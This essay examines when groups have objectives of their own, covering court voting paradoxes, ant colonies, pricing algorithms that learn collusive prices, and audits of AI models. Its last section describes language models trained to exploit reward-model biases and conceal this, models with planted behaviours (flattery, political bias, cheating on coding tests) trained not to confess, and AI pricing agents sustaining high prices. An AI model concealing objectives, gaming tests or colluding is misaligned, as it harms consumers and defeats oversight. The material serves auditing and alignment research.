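| | Was there a contract? | Did he break it? | Must he pay? |
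|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict each other. If the court votes on the conclusion, the defendant doesn't pay, and the court can't explain why, since a majority accepts each of the two reasons for making him pay. If it votes on the two premises and applies the law to the results, he pays, although two of the three judges think he shouldn't. With a third premise, such as whether the contract was legal, voting on premises can produce a conclusion that every judge rejects. This happens if each judge denies a different premise, because all three premises then pass by two votes to one.

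Legal scholars found this paradox in courts. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, generalises it under the name *discursive dilemma* and argues that it will arise for any group that declares purposes and tries to live up to them. Such a group makes decisions over months or years. For example, a club might vote in spring to keep its fees low, in summer to mend its roof and in autumn not to borrow money, although it can't pay for the roof without higher fees or a loan. A majority of reasonable people could support each decision. The club then has to give up one of them, and may have to raise fees that most members wanted to keep low. Pettit calls this imposing the discipline of reason on the group as a whole, and thinks groups that do it are subjects with intentions of their own.

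When the court votes on premises, an observer can test the hypothesis that it believes there was a contract, believes the defendant broke it, and aims to enforce contracts. This hypothesis correctly predicts the court's order in this case, while a prediction based on what most judges think about the conclusion will be wrong. It also correctly predicts that the court will change its order if new evidence convinces Judge B that there was no contract.

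### Whether the members must understand the procedure

The judges know that they are deciding a case, but the procedure would work even if they didn't. A clerk could send each judge the two questions by post, count the answers and issue the order. Judges B and C might never learn that the court had ordered a payment they both opposed. The clerk would have to understand the rule for combining the answers, unless it were simple enough for anyone to follow without knowing its purpose.

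A custom could supply such a rule. In a hypothetical village of nine households, a messenger asks each household every autumn whether its well is low and whether its grain store is nearly empty. If each question gets a yes from most households, everybody moves to a winter camp by the river. The villagers say that the ancestors like to hear these questions. One year six wells are low and six stores are nearly empty, but only three households have both problems. The village moves, even though most households would have stayed if each had applied the same two conditions to itself.

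By List and Pettit's conditions, this village has something like beliefs about its water and food, which it gathers from its members and acts on. No member needs to know what the questions achieve. The village's objectives are harder to identify. If the river dried up and the villagers still moved to the camp whenever the answers were yes, their moves would not be directed at finding water. Finding water would at most be the custom's selected function. If the messenger also asked whether the river was flowing, the village could adjust to more circumstances, still without anyone understanding why.

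A group can therefore hold an attitude without its members understanding how it formed. But their ignorance limits what the group can do when the procedure fails. Somebody in Pettit's club has to notice that the three decisions conflict. If nobody in the village can tell that the answers no longer have anything to do with water, only luck or the slow disappearance of villages with bad customs will correct the mistake.

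### Describing the group through its members

Many philosophers think that talk of a group's aims is only shorthand. On their view, we can replace "the court believes that there was a contract" with statements about Judges A, B and C and the rule they follow, and this leaves no belief to attribute to the court itself. They also hold that we shouldn't credit a system with more of a mind than we need to explain its behaviour.

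Some groups can clearly be described entirely by talking about individuals. If the members authorise a leader to speak for them, as Thomas Hobbes imagined, the group's aims are whatever the leader decides, and Pettit agrees that such a description leaves nothing out. The court is less simple. Three judges can answer two yes-or-no questions in 64 ways, and 16 of these make the defendant pay. In six of the 16, most of the judges think he shouldn't. A paraphrase can list all 16 combinations, but you only need to know what they have in common to predict the court's next decision. Dennett made the same point about Martians who could calculate a stockbroker's every movement and still miss the pattern in the market.

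The objection is stronger when members vote strategically. Suppose Judge B sees that the defendant is going to lose, and falsely answers that there was no contract. The court now finds by two votes to one that there was no contract, and the defendant keeps his money, as B wanted. Only Judge C believes this finding, but an observer who treated the court as a single believer would say that the evidence had persuaded it. To predict what the court will do next time, we need to know what B wants and what B expects the others to do. Whether a group is worth treating as an agent therefore depends partly on how honestly its members take part, which we can only find out by looking at the members themselves.

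Orderly results also don't require a group agent. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit wrote in 1978 about *invisible-hand explanations*, which account for a social pattern that looks designed by showing how people produced it without designing it. Curren (1987), in *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered*, describes Ullmann-Margalit's most detailed example, the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Seventy people, 35 white and 35 black, live in a row of houses in random order. Each wants not to be in a minority in their neighbourhood, meaning their own house and the four on either side. Anyone dissatisfied moves to the nearest place where they would be satisfied. After two rounds of moving, nobody wants to move again, and the row consists of six segregated clusters.

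The clusters do not show that the row, or a secret committee, was trying to keep the races apart. Suppose instead that black and white residents start out alternating from one end of the row to the other. For each person in the middle, five of the nine nearest houses, counting their own, belong to their own group, and nobody near the ends is in a minority either. Everyone is satisfied, so nobody moves, and the row stays fully mixed. A system that aimed at segregation would have broken up this arrangement.

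Ullmann-Margalit assumed that the people in such explanations neither foresee nor intend the pattern. Curren thinks this is stricter than necessary. Someone in a free market might foresee the price of beets, and even try to bring it about, but the explanation still holds if they can't affect the price. Curren only requires that no person or group has all of the foresight, will and power needed to produce the result. The explanation can therefore cover practices whose effects some participants understand. Foucault's and Bourdieu's strategies without a strategist could be explained this way if historians could supply the missing steps. High prices among firms that use software to set them might be too.

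Ullmann-Margalit's second kind is functional explanation by selection, which Curren illustrates with Merton's account of the Hopi ceremonies. Curren finds the idea problematic and argues that any successful explanation of this kind would be a special case of the first kind. He thinks we need something closer to Cummins's analysis of how the parts of a system work together to explain why a pattern lasts. These explanations don't require a village that wants solidarity, but they are compatible with one, because a group's decision procedure is also a set of parts that work together.

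### Unity of purpose

A group agent's parts have to work towards the same end, at least most of the time. The philosopher Samir Okasha has studied a similar requirement in biology, where scientists often describe organisms as if they were trying to survive and reproduce. In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), he asks whether such descriptions are objective facts, a human bias or a useful way to find hypotheses. According to a review of his work in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his condition for using them is *unity of purpose*. We can treat something as a biological agent only if its traits serve a single overall goal, usually fitness, just as we can explain a person's actions by their beliefs and desires only if these fit together.

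A hawk's eyes, wings and claws all help it to catch food and leave offspring. But a gene could end up in more than its usual share of the hawk's sperm while making the hawk less fertile. If most of a hawk's genes behaved like this, its traits would serve many different ends, and we couldn't predict much by asking what would be good for the hawk. Such genes are rare, so organisms usually meet Okasha's condition. Groups meet it less often, because their members can usually gain at each other's expense.

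The biologist Andy Gardner thinks Okasha pays too much attention to whether the idea of agency describes organisms well. Gardner (2019) argues that usefulness justifies a scientific concept, so the important question is whether treating something as an agent leads to testable hypotheses. Both could be right, because unity of purpose may be what makes the predictions succeed. If so, an observer who finds that a group's members pursue conflicting goals should expect predictions that treat the group as an agent to fail.

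### When selection favours the good of the group

In 2009 Gardner and Grafen, in *Capturing the superorganism*, worked out mathematically when natural selection would justify treating a group as an agent that maximises its own reproductive success. They began with an equation from the geneticist George Price, which divides the change in a gene's frequency into two parts:

> expected change in *p* = cov(*w*<sub>*i*</sub>, *p*<sub>*i*</sub>) + E[ cov(*w*<sub>*ij*</sub>, *p*<sub>*ij*</sub>) ]

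Here *p*<sub>*ij*</sub> records whether member *j* of group *i* carries the gene, and *w*<sub>*ij*</sub> is that member's expected number of offspring relative to the population average. *p*<sub>*i*</sub> and *w*<sub>*i*</sub> are the averages for group *i*. The first covariance is positive if groups where the gene is more common do better than other groups. The second is positive if carriers do better than other members of their own group, and E averages this second covariance over all the groups.

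Suppose that a gene makes animals help their companions, and that there are two groups of four:

| | Helpers | Offspring per helper | Offspring per non-helper | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 3 of 4 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Second group | 1 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The group with more helpers does much better, which adds 0.05 to the gene's frequency. But within each group, helpers have 0.4 fewer offspring than non-helpers, which subtracts 0.075. Helpers therefore fall from 50% of the population to 47.5%. An observer who thought the groups were maximising their own success would have predicted that helping would spread. Helping would have spread to 55% if all the members of a group had the same expected number of offspring.

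Gardner and Grafen listed six links that should hold between the spread of genes and the success of groups to justify comparing a group to an agent. For example, if every group is already doing as well as it can, no rare new gene should be able to spread, but if all groups do equally badly, some new gene should be able to. And if no gene is spreading and no new one could, every group should be doing as well as it can.

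All six links hold when the members of each group are genetically identical, because they then have nothing to compete over. Four hold when the members differ but all have the same expected success. The other two fail because an improvement might need a specific mixture of members, and nothing ensures that they will end up in the same group. The population can therefore get stuck in a state that is worse for every group. If the members differ and can also compete, none of the six links is guaranteed.

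Gardner and Grafen accept that no real species meets this demanding standard perfectly. They think the comparison is still useful where competition within the group is negligible, as it nearly is in honeybee colonies, whose workers police one another's reproduction. *Group adaptation, formal darwinism and contextual analysis* re-examines the conditions and distinguishes two ways of understanding the links that have different implications. The 2009 model also assumed that all members are alike when biologists count them. In *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, Twyman and Gardner (2025) extend the theory to colonies in which some members breed and others work.

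Gardner and Grafen also argue that policing can't itself be an adaptation of the group. Selection can shape a group for its own good only after something has suppressed the competition inside it, so the suppression must have another explanation. Honeybee workers, for instance, may police each other because this favours their closer relatives, regardless of its effect on the colony.

### What this means for people

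Human groups almost never meet these conditions. Villagers and employees are not clones, and they compete for land, pay and promotion. The theorem concerns genes, but a similar problem arises when people copy each other's customs. Suppose a village prospers if its households maintain a shared canal, but a household that skips this work has more time for its own fields. If people copy their richest neighbours, neglect can spread within every village even though it makes each village poorer. In that case, the benefit to the village wouldn't be a good reason to expect it to maintain its canal.

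Some human arrangements suppress competition within a group. For example, a fishing crew that divides every catch equally removes one reason for its members to work against each other. Gardner and Grafen's model requires only that members have the same expected success, so giving the whole catch to one member by a fair lottery would work as well in this respect. But we shouldn't assume that a crew adopted equal shares for the good of the crew, since each member may simply have wanted to stop the others from taking more.

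People with conflicting interests may still be able to form a group agent. Gardner and Grafen ask what selection would design a group to do. They wrote the objective into their model themselves, so it is closer to a selected function than to something the group steers towards. List and Pettit's court can act consistently although its judges disagree, because they all accept the outcome of the vote. A procedure can unify a group whose members' interests conflict, as long as the members follow it even when they would gain by breaking it.

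An observer can look for occasions when the members' own interests conflict with the group's decision. Suppose a dairy cooperative votes to sell its milk only through its own shop, and a private buyer then offers the farmers a higher price. If they keep bringing their milk to the shop, or if the cooperative catches and fines those who don't, we can use the cooperative's decision to predict where the milk will go. If most of them sell to the private buyer at night, the decision is little help, and we have to make the prediction from what each farmer wants. The same cooperative might control where its members sell their milk but not how they treat their cows, so it could own an objective about milk sales without owning one about the treatment of cows.

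By 1906, the two factions at Oraibi had no procedure that both would accept, so it would have been a mistake to ask what the village wanted. Each faction might still have had aims of its own. If Whiteley is right about the conspiracy, the aim of ending the old order belonged to the leaders of both factions but not to either faction as a whole.

### Ants that choose a nest

Ant colonies are a good place to look for preferences that a group has and its members lack, because experimenters can give the same choice to a whole colony and to a single ant. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes an experiment that Stephen Pratt and his student Susan Edwards published in 2009. They studied *Temnothorax curvispinosus*, an ant so small that a colony of 50 to 200 can live inside an acorn. When a nest is damaged beyond repair, scouts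 search for a new one, and if enough of them gather at the same site, they start carrying their nestmates to it.

Pratt and Edwards offered 26 colonies two artificial nests, each better than the other in one way. Nest A was dark inside, which suggests thick walls, but its entrance was large and hard to defend. Nest B had a small entrance but was bright. The colonies split roughly equally between them. The researchers then added a decoy, a third nest that was clearly worse than one of the two, such as one that resembled nest B but was even brighter.

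A decoy should make no difference to a chooser with settled preferences. If you like tea and coffee equally, an offer of cold coffee shouldn't make you prefer hot coffee to tea. But people, honeybees and hummingbirds often shift towards the option that looks good beside the decoy, apparently because they judge each option by comparing it with the others. Pratt and Edwards expected the colonies to make this mistake too, but found no effect. With 26 colonies, chance could easily change the share that chose nest A by ten percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

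In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2011) then gave the choice to isolated ants as well as to colonies. The isolated ants changed their preference between the two good nests after visiting an unattractive decoy, but whole colonies kept the same preferences with or without it. Random errors by individual ants would tend to cancel out in a large group. The decoy, however, pushes every ant that compares the nests in the same direction, so adding up their choices would only have reproduced the error.

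Pratt's explanation is that an ant in a colony usually knows about only one of the nests, so it cannot compare them. The colony can still choose the better nest. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* describes a simple model in which each ant either accepts a nest and recruits others to it, or rejects it and keeps searching. If more ants accept the better nest, it gains recruits faster and sooner reaches the number at which they begin to carry the colony there. The model reproduces the colony's choices although no ant in it compares nests.

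The numbers of ants at the two sites therefore function partly like a belief about which nest is better, since they depend on the quality of the nests and cause the colony to move. No single ant holds this information, just as no judge needs to hold the court's combination of views. Someone who prefers to paraphrase can point out that the rule in each ant explains everything the colony does. But we can better predict where the colony will go by asking which nest it would prefer than by studying how a lone ant chooses.

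Groups are not simply more rational than their members, though. Other experiments have found further differences between lone ants and colonies:

| Task | Isolated ants | Colonies |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two similar nests rather than two less similar ones | Take longer, although a mistake would cost less | Decide faster |
| A difficult comparison | Do worse | Do better |
| An easy comparison | Do better | Do worse |

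The result about time comes from *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants*, and *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* summarises the other two results. The way a colony decides helps it with some problems and hinders it with others.

It may also be unfair to call the lone ants irrational. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* warns that workers rarely decide anything alone and did not evolve to maximise their fitness as individuals. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, are similarly sceptical of claims that real groups are rational although their members are not. They argue that people in an *information cascade*, who each rely on what earlier people chose, may be cooperating to gain knowledge. A lone ant may likewise be using a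 rule that works well when many others are searching too. Even so, the colony still differs from the lone ants, since only the colony's preferences stayed the same when the decoy appeared.

Consistent preferences still don't show what the colony's objective is. It may be looking for a safe home, or only for a dark space with a small entrance, since such spaces in acorns are usually safe. Researchers could test this by giving a colony a dark nest with walls so thin that they soon collapse, then seeing whether it chooses another nest of the same kind. The result would apply only to nest choice, where all the ants need the same thing. Gardner and Grafen point out that even sterile workers can be in conflict over how many males and females their colony raises. On that question, we might have to ask what the workers and the queen each want, and we might find that the colony has no preference.

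## Pricing algorithms that keep prices high without an agreement

Economists who study pricing software can read the code of every seller, whereas biologists have to infer an ant's decision rule from what the ant does. In simulated markets, economists have found that pricing programs keep prices high together, although the programs exchange no messages and nobody wrote a joint strategy for them. The programmers gave each seller one objective, its own profit. It is less clear whether the high prices are an objective of the sellers as a group or only a by-product.

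### How a program learns to set prices

Most of these experiments use *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. In the best-known one, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with two sellers whose products are similar but not identical. Each seller can charge any of 15 prices and remembers only the two prices from the previous period, so it can find itself in 15 × 15 = 225 situations. It keeps a table with a number for every price in every situation, 3,375 numbers in all. Each number estimates the profit the seller will earn from now on if it charges that price now. In every period, the seller goes through four steps:

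1. It finds the row of the table for the two prices charged in the last period.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest number in that row, but sometimes picks a price at random.
3. It observes its own profit and the other seller's new price.
4. It corrects the number for the price it has just charged.

The correction is

> new number = (1 − α) × old number + α × (profit + δ × highest number in the next row)

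Here α sets how quickly the seller learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to later profits. Calvano and colleagues mostly used α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95. Suppose the old number is 5, the seller earns 0.3, and the highest number in the next row is 6. The new number is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 6) = 5.15. The price did slightly better than expected, so the seller becomes a little more likely to charge it in that situation again.

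The sellers start with no information about their customers or each other. At first they choose prices entirely at random, but after a million periods they do so only about 2% of the time. Each treats the other's price as just another part of its circumstances.

Each unit costs 1 to supply. If each of the two sellers charged the best price given what the other charges, both would charge about 1.47 and earn about 0.22 per period. A monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.92 and earn about 0.34 on each. Over 1,000 sessions, the programs settled at an average profit of about 0.32, which is 85% of the way from the competitive profit to the monopoly profit. The average was 64% of the way with three sellers and 56% with four.

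### The forced price cut

High prices don't show why neither seller undercuts the other. A cut might be unprofitable because the other seller would respond to it, or it might be profitable but neither pricing program has found that out. Prices would be the same under both explanations until a seller cuts its price, so we need a test to tell them apart.

Calvano and colleagues let the prices settle, then forced one seller to charge, for one period, the price that would earn it the most in that period. Both sellers then followed their tables again. The other seller responded by cutting its own price. From 1.78, for example, the price dropped to about 1.54 regardless of the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The seller that had been forced to cut lost 3–4% of its long-run profit on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95%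 of cases.

This is better evidence of a punishment strategy than the high prices are, because it shows what a seller would do in a situation that no longer arises. Two other results fit the same interpretation. Sellers without a memory, which can't respond to a price cut, earned profits only slightly above the competitive level. When Calvano and colleagues lowered δ to 0.35, so that later losses hardly counted, the profit gain fell from 85% to 16%.

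### Collusion or a failure to explore

Economists usually reserve the word *collusion* for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding and punishing each other. In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, Abada and Lambin (2023) argue that programs can appear to collude without doing this. They simulated programs that buy and sell a storable good, with an application to batteries. The programs quickly reached outcomes that looked collusive, and Abada and Lambin showed that imperfect exploration could be the cause.

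This could happen with Q-learning when a seller tries a low price just as the other seller, experimenting at random, tries an even lower one. The first seller earns little and records a low estimate of what its price earns. If it rarely experiments afterwards, it may never find out that the low price is usually profitable.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, accept that both kinds of case exist and call them genuine and spurious collusion. They compared two ways of exploring. In one, sellers choose prices at random, less and less often. In the other, optimistic initialization, every number in a seller's table starts far too high. Each price the seller tries then earns less than the table predicts, so it switches to another, and it stops exploring once the numbers match what it earns. Sellers without a memory learned to charge close to cost when they explored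 at random, but settled on much higher prices when they started with optimistic tables. Sellers without a memory can't punish each other, so these high prices can't depend on punishment.

Several observations can therefore separate the two explanations:

| Change | If learned punishment keeps prices high | If incomplete exploration keeps prices high |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the sellers' memory | Prices fall to near the competitive level | Prices can stay high |
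| Make later profits count for almost nothing | Prices fall | Prices can stay high |
| Add more random exploration | Prices can stay high | Prices fall |
| Force one seller to undercut | The other responds so that the cut doesn't pay | The cut may pay |

Another test is to pit the program against one that learns better, which should find any profitable price cut the first program missed. Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov report in *Collusion by mistake* that some more sophisticated algorithms exploited the seemingly collusive ones in simulations. They conclude that better algorithms may sometimes solve the problem of high prices rather than worsen it.

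Sellers can also keep prices high without either punishment or Q-learning. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies programs that estimate how demand depends on price and then choose the price that looks best. Suppose two competing programs each leave the other's price out of the estimate, and they happen to raise their prices together. Each loses few customers because the other's price has risen too. Each program then estimates that higher prices lose few customers, and raises its price again. The paper shows that the prices can become correlated in this way even if the sellers experiment independently.

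Threats and badly designed algorithms may not explain every case of high prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that prices can be high without either, because a seller that deploys an algorithm commits itself to a way of responding.

### A closer look at the punishment

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the forced price cut with 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (October 2026). They switched off learning after training so they could calculate exactly what each pair would do in all 225 situations. Their results matched the original ones. The other seller cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and the forced cut was unprofitable in 92%.

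They then forced a seller to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. The other seller cut its price in 960 of the pairs, just as if the first had undercut it. Epivent and Lambin had already found this pattern. Calvano and colleagues replied in 2023 that a punishment strategy may respond to any departure from the usual price. That is true in theory, though they agreed it was puzzling that programs would learn this by trial and error.

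The return to high prices was also weak evidence. In 914 pairs, the two tables led to the same final price or cycle of prices from every possible situation, so prices would have returned after any disturbance. Pairs with tables of random numbers returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, compared with 99% for trained pairs, though the random pairs took almost three times as long. A pair of tables could also lead back to the usual prices by way of low ones, whatever had disturbed them. This weakens an argument that Calvano and colleagues made in 2020. After a small forced cut, both of their sellers' prices fell further before rising, which they argued a system merely returning to rest would not do.

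In the most important test, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated each seller's most profitable plan against the other's fixed table, allowing for cuts over more than one period. This plan would have raised the seller's long-run profit by 17.5% on average, and both sellers were already doing the best they could in only one pair. So although the other seller's response makes a single cut unprofitable, many sellers could still gain from a better plan that they never tried.

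This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper, which reported that in about half of its sessions both sellers ended up doing the best they could against each other, at least in the situations they normally reached. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret the earlier calculation as considering only one change at a time. Calvano and colleagues also trained their sellers until behaviour was stable, whereas Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained most of theirs for a fixed two million periods. When they used the original stopping rule on five pairs, the best plan still gained 10.4%.

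*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced programs learned to set collusive prices much faster in some runs, and that each program's strategy was a best response to the other's. So genuine collusion between programs seems possible, even if many Q-learning sellers don't achieve it.

### Whose strategy it is

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired sellers that had trained with different partners. The average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues had found a similarly sharp drop when they swapped partners but let the sellers keep learning. Those sellers learned to cooperate again in less than a tenth of the original time. High prices therefore depend on the match between two particular sellers' tables, rather than on a general strategy in either table.

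The strategy is hard to attribute to the pair, because a pair aiming for high joint profits should not start a price war when one seller moves towards the monopoly price. The pair reliably returns to a particular combination of prices, but that is not enough for it to have an objective, let alone the beliefs and decisions of a group agent. The only clear objective in this market is each seller's own profit, which the programmers supplied.

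We should also be careful about calling deterrence the selected function of the price cuts. Step 4 credits a low price with the profits that follow it, but gives it no direct credit for preventing the other seller's cuts. A response could therefore deter undercutting even if that isn't why it survived.

### Sellers that write down their plans

Q-learning may matter little in practice. It learns slowly, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that there is no evidence that many firms use it to set prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested sellers run by the language model GPT-4 in almost the same market. They told each seller in ordinary English to maximise its long-run profit. They didn't suggest cooperating with competitors or retaliating against them, or mention that the other seller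 was also a program.

Each seller saw up to 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits. The model keeps no memory between periods, so it also wrote plans and insights for its next turn. The researchers compared two sets of instructions. In one, they told the seller not to do anything that would undermine profitability. In the other, they encouraged it to try risky or aggressive options and reminded it that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more.

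Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times for 300 periods. Prices rose above the competitive level under both, but the first version led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. A merchant could easily choose either wording without thinking about competitors. Fish and colleagues report in an August 2026 revision of the paper that the results also hold for a newer model, GPT-5.2.

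The written plans provide a kind of evidence that a Q-learning table can't. Of 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. A model's stated reasons may not be what determines its price, so the researchers tested whether the plans affected it. They reset the simulation to an earlier period, replaced a seller's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its insights. The seller then charged more than it had the first time, by about 5% of the monopolist's markup. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting instead, it charged less by about the same amount.

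Erasing the insights could have changed prices by itself, but that wouldn't explain why the two sentences moved prices in opposite directions. The plans therefore influence what the sellers charge. Avoiding a price war is more like an intention than anything in a Q-learning table is, because the seller represents the aim in words and acts on it. But the effect is small and few plans mention price wars, so this aim probably explains only part of the high prices.

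The sellers' prices are also consistent with mild punishment of price cuts. Under the first set of instructions, when one seller's price was lower by 1, the other's tended to be about 0.10 lower in the next period, compared with only 0.02 under the second set. These are correlations from ordinary play, so they are weaker evidence than the response to a forced price cut would be.

Adding sellers makes high prices harder to maintain. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that three language-model sellers that valued later profits raised prices by 36%, while four raised them by 11% and five by 3%. When Q-learning sellers faced language-model sellers, prices stayed near the competitive level for all 1,000 periods. They might not stay there in a longer experiment, since a Q-learning seller that starts untrained can need hundreds of thousands of periods to settle on a strategy.

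### What the law requires

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Sellers who watch each other's public prices and independently decide to charge the same high price haven't made an agreement just by doing so. The same is true if each seller lets its own program set the price. Section 1 would apply if the firms had agreed to use the programs to keep prices up. Calvano and colleagues warned in 2020 that collusion learned by programs would escape a policy that typically targets only explicit agreements. den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel note that this worry has inspired various proposals to change competition law.

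One such proposal was a bill Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2024. According to the summary quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024), it would prohibit pricing algorithms that can facilitate collusion by using competitors' non-public data. The sellers in these experiments saw only each other's prices, which many online shops display publicly, so such a ban might not cover them.

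Officials expect firms to understand their software. Fish and colleagues quote a 2026 speech by Daniel Glad, a senior official for criminal enforcement at the Justice Department's antitrust division, who said that "'The model did it' is not compliance". But he was talking about what counts as a serious compliance programme, and a firm could fully understand its software without having agreed on anything with a competitor.

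A firm may also struggle to predict what its program will do. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, the answer was no. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) suggests that regulators may have to examine the instructions firms give such models and the models' written reasoning, as well as prices and code.

Investigators can test a pricing program in ways they can't test a human cartel. Calvano and colleagues point out that a court can demand the program and run it in a simulated copy of the market. The court could force one seller to cut its price and see whether the other sellers' responses make the cut unprofitable. It should also try longer cuts, price rises and programs that the tested one hasn't faced before, since a single cut can make a pair of programs look more like a cartel than it is. Even if these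 tests showed that the programs really punish price cuts, that would explain how they keep prices high without showing that their owners had agreed to it.

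## Looking for objectives inside trained AI models

A court could learn a lot about how a firm's pricing program behaves by running it in a simulated market, but several objectives might still fit that behaviour. Researchers with a copy of an AI model can also record and change the numbers inside it while it runs. They hope to find out what the model steers towards, which may differ both from what its training rewarded and from what its behaviour usually achieves.

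The standard example is a 2022 experiment in which Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained programs to play CoinRun, a video game whose character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the programs earned a reward for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the character often ran past it to the end. The programs' behaviour had reached the coin in familiar levels, but they weren't steering towards it. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that in new circumstances a program stays skilful but pursues something that only coincided with the reward during training. In much the same way, couples who use contraception depart from what natural selection favoured.

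Moving the coin was a way to separate the candidate objectives, but it ruled out only one. The program might have been steering towards the end of the level, or it might just have tended to go right. A level that doubled back to the left would help distinguish these two possibilities.

A language model can also learn something simpler than its trainers wanted. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes an attempt to make a model leave certain ingredients out of its own dishes. Rewarding the model for avoiding them raised its compliance from 4% to about 90%. But it had learned to suppress the words rather than follow a rule about its own cooking. Its score fell from 93% to 14% on a test of whether it still knew about the ingredients when asked about somebody else.

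### Auditing models with planted objectives

Researchers can check a method for finding objectives by giving a model a known objective and seeing whether the method finds it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), using a language model trained to seek high scores from *reward models*, the programs that rate a chatbot's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing biases in these programs, then trained it to exploit some of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model began to exploit other biases it had only read about. This is good evidence of an objective, because a model that had only learned separate rewarded habits would not have exploited the new biases.

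Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had planted. Three of them found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three could study the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The successful teams' methods included examining internal features, writing prompts to draw the behaviour out, and searching the training data. A team that found the invented documents learned what somebody had tried to teach the model, as a historian might from a founder's letters, but it still had to check what the model did.

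People can't repeat such a game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models for an automated investigator to examine. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or trying to make users emotionally attached. They taught some models the behaviour with example conversations and others with documents describing it. They also used one of two methods to train each model not to confess.

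The investigator, itself a language model, questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

| What the investigator could use besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that made the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
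| Many answers whose opening words were already fixed | 51.6% |
| Internal changes meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Another language model wrote the varied prompts for the three best tools. Tools that used the models' internals helped less. Five of these raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models that had received the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models that had received the stronger training.

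One of these tools, a *sparse autoencoder*, breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often recognise as topics. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The investigator identified this behaviour in one of 16 attempts by conversation alone, in eight when it could see features related to regulation and criticism of government, and in 15 when it used varied prompts with fixed openings. In another case, the features pointed to programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed that the model was cheating by writing the expected test answers into its programs.

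These scores measure how well an investigator can name a behaviour, which may not involve an objective. One model became more cheerful as a conversation went on, which could be a habit with no aim. If its aim were to make users attached to it, it should try something else when cheerfulness failed, but an investigator could name the behaviour without testing for this.

Planted objectives may also be unusually easy to find. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes an audit of models trained to promote an imaginary dessert, Lunaria Mousse, or one of two other causes. The researchers compared the models' internal features on prompts that brought out the objective and on ordinary prompts. A feature matching the planted objective ranked first in all six paired runs. But the researchers already knew which prompts to compare, and a feature active when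 the text mentions mousse might track the topic without making the model promote it. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviour instilled by narrow training leaves clearer traces than behaviour that develops gradually, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether success with planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

### Reading goals from internal activity

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect whether a system pursues goals at all, without first guessing which ones. They began with *policies*, rules that specify what to do in each situation. They imagined drawing policies from two pools. Both contain policies that are nearly the best for some randomly chosen reward function. In the first pool, these functions are *sparse*, meaning that they reward only a few situations, so a good policy may have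 to plan many steps ahead. In the second, they can reward any situation. The score of a policy π is

> G(π) = P(π | sparse rewards) / P(π | any rewards)

If the two pools are equally likely and a classifier gives an 80% chance that a policy came from the first, the policy's score is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

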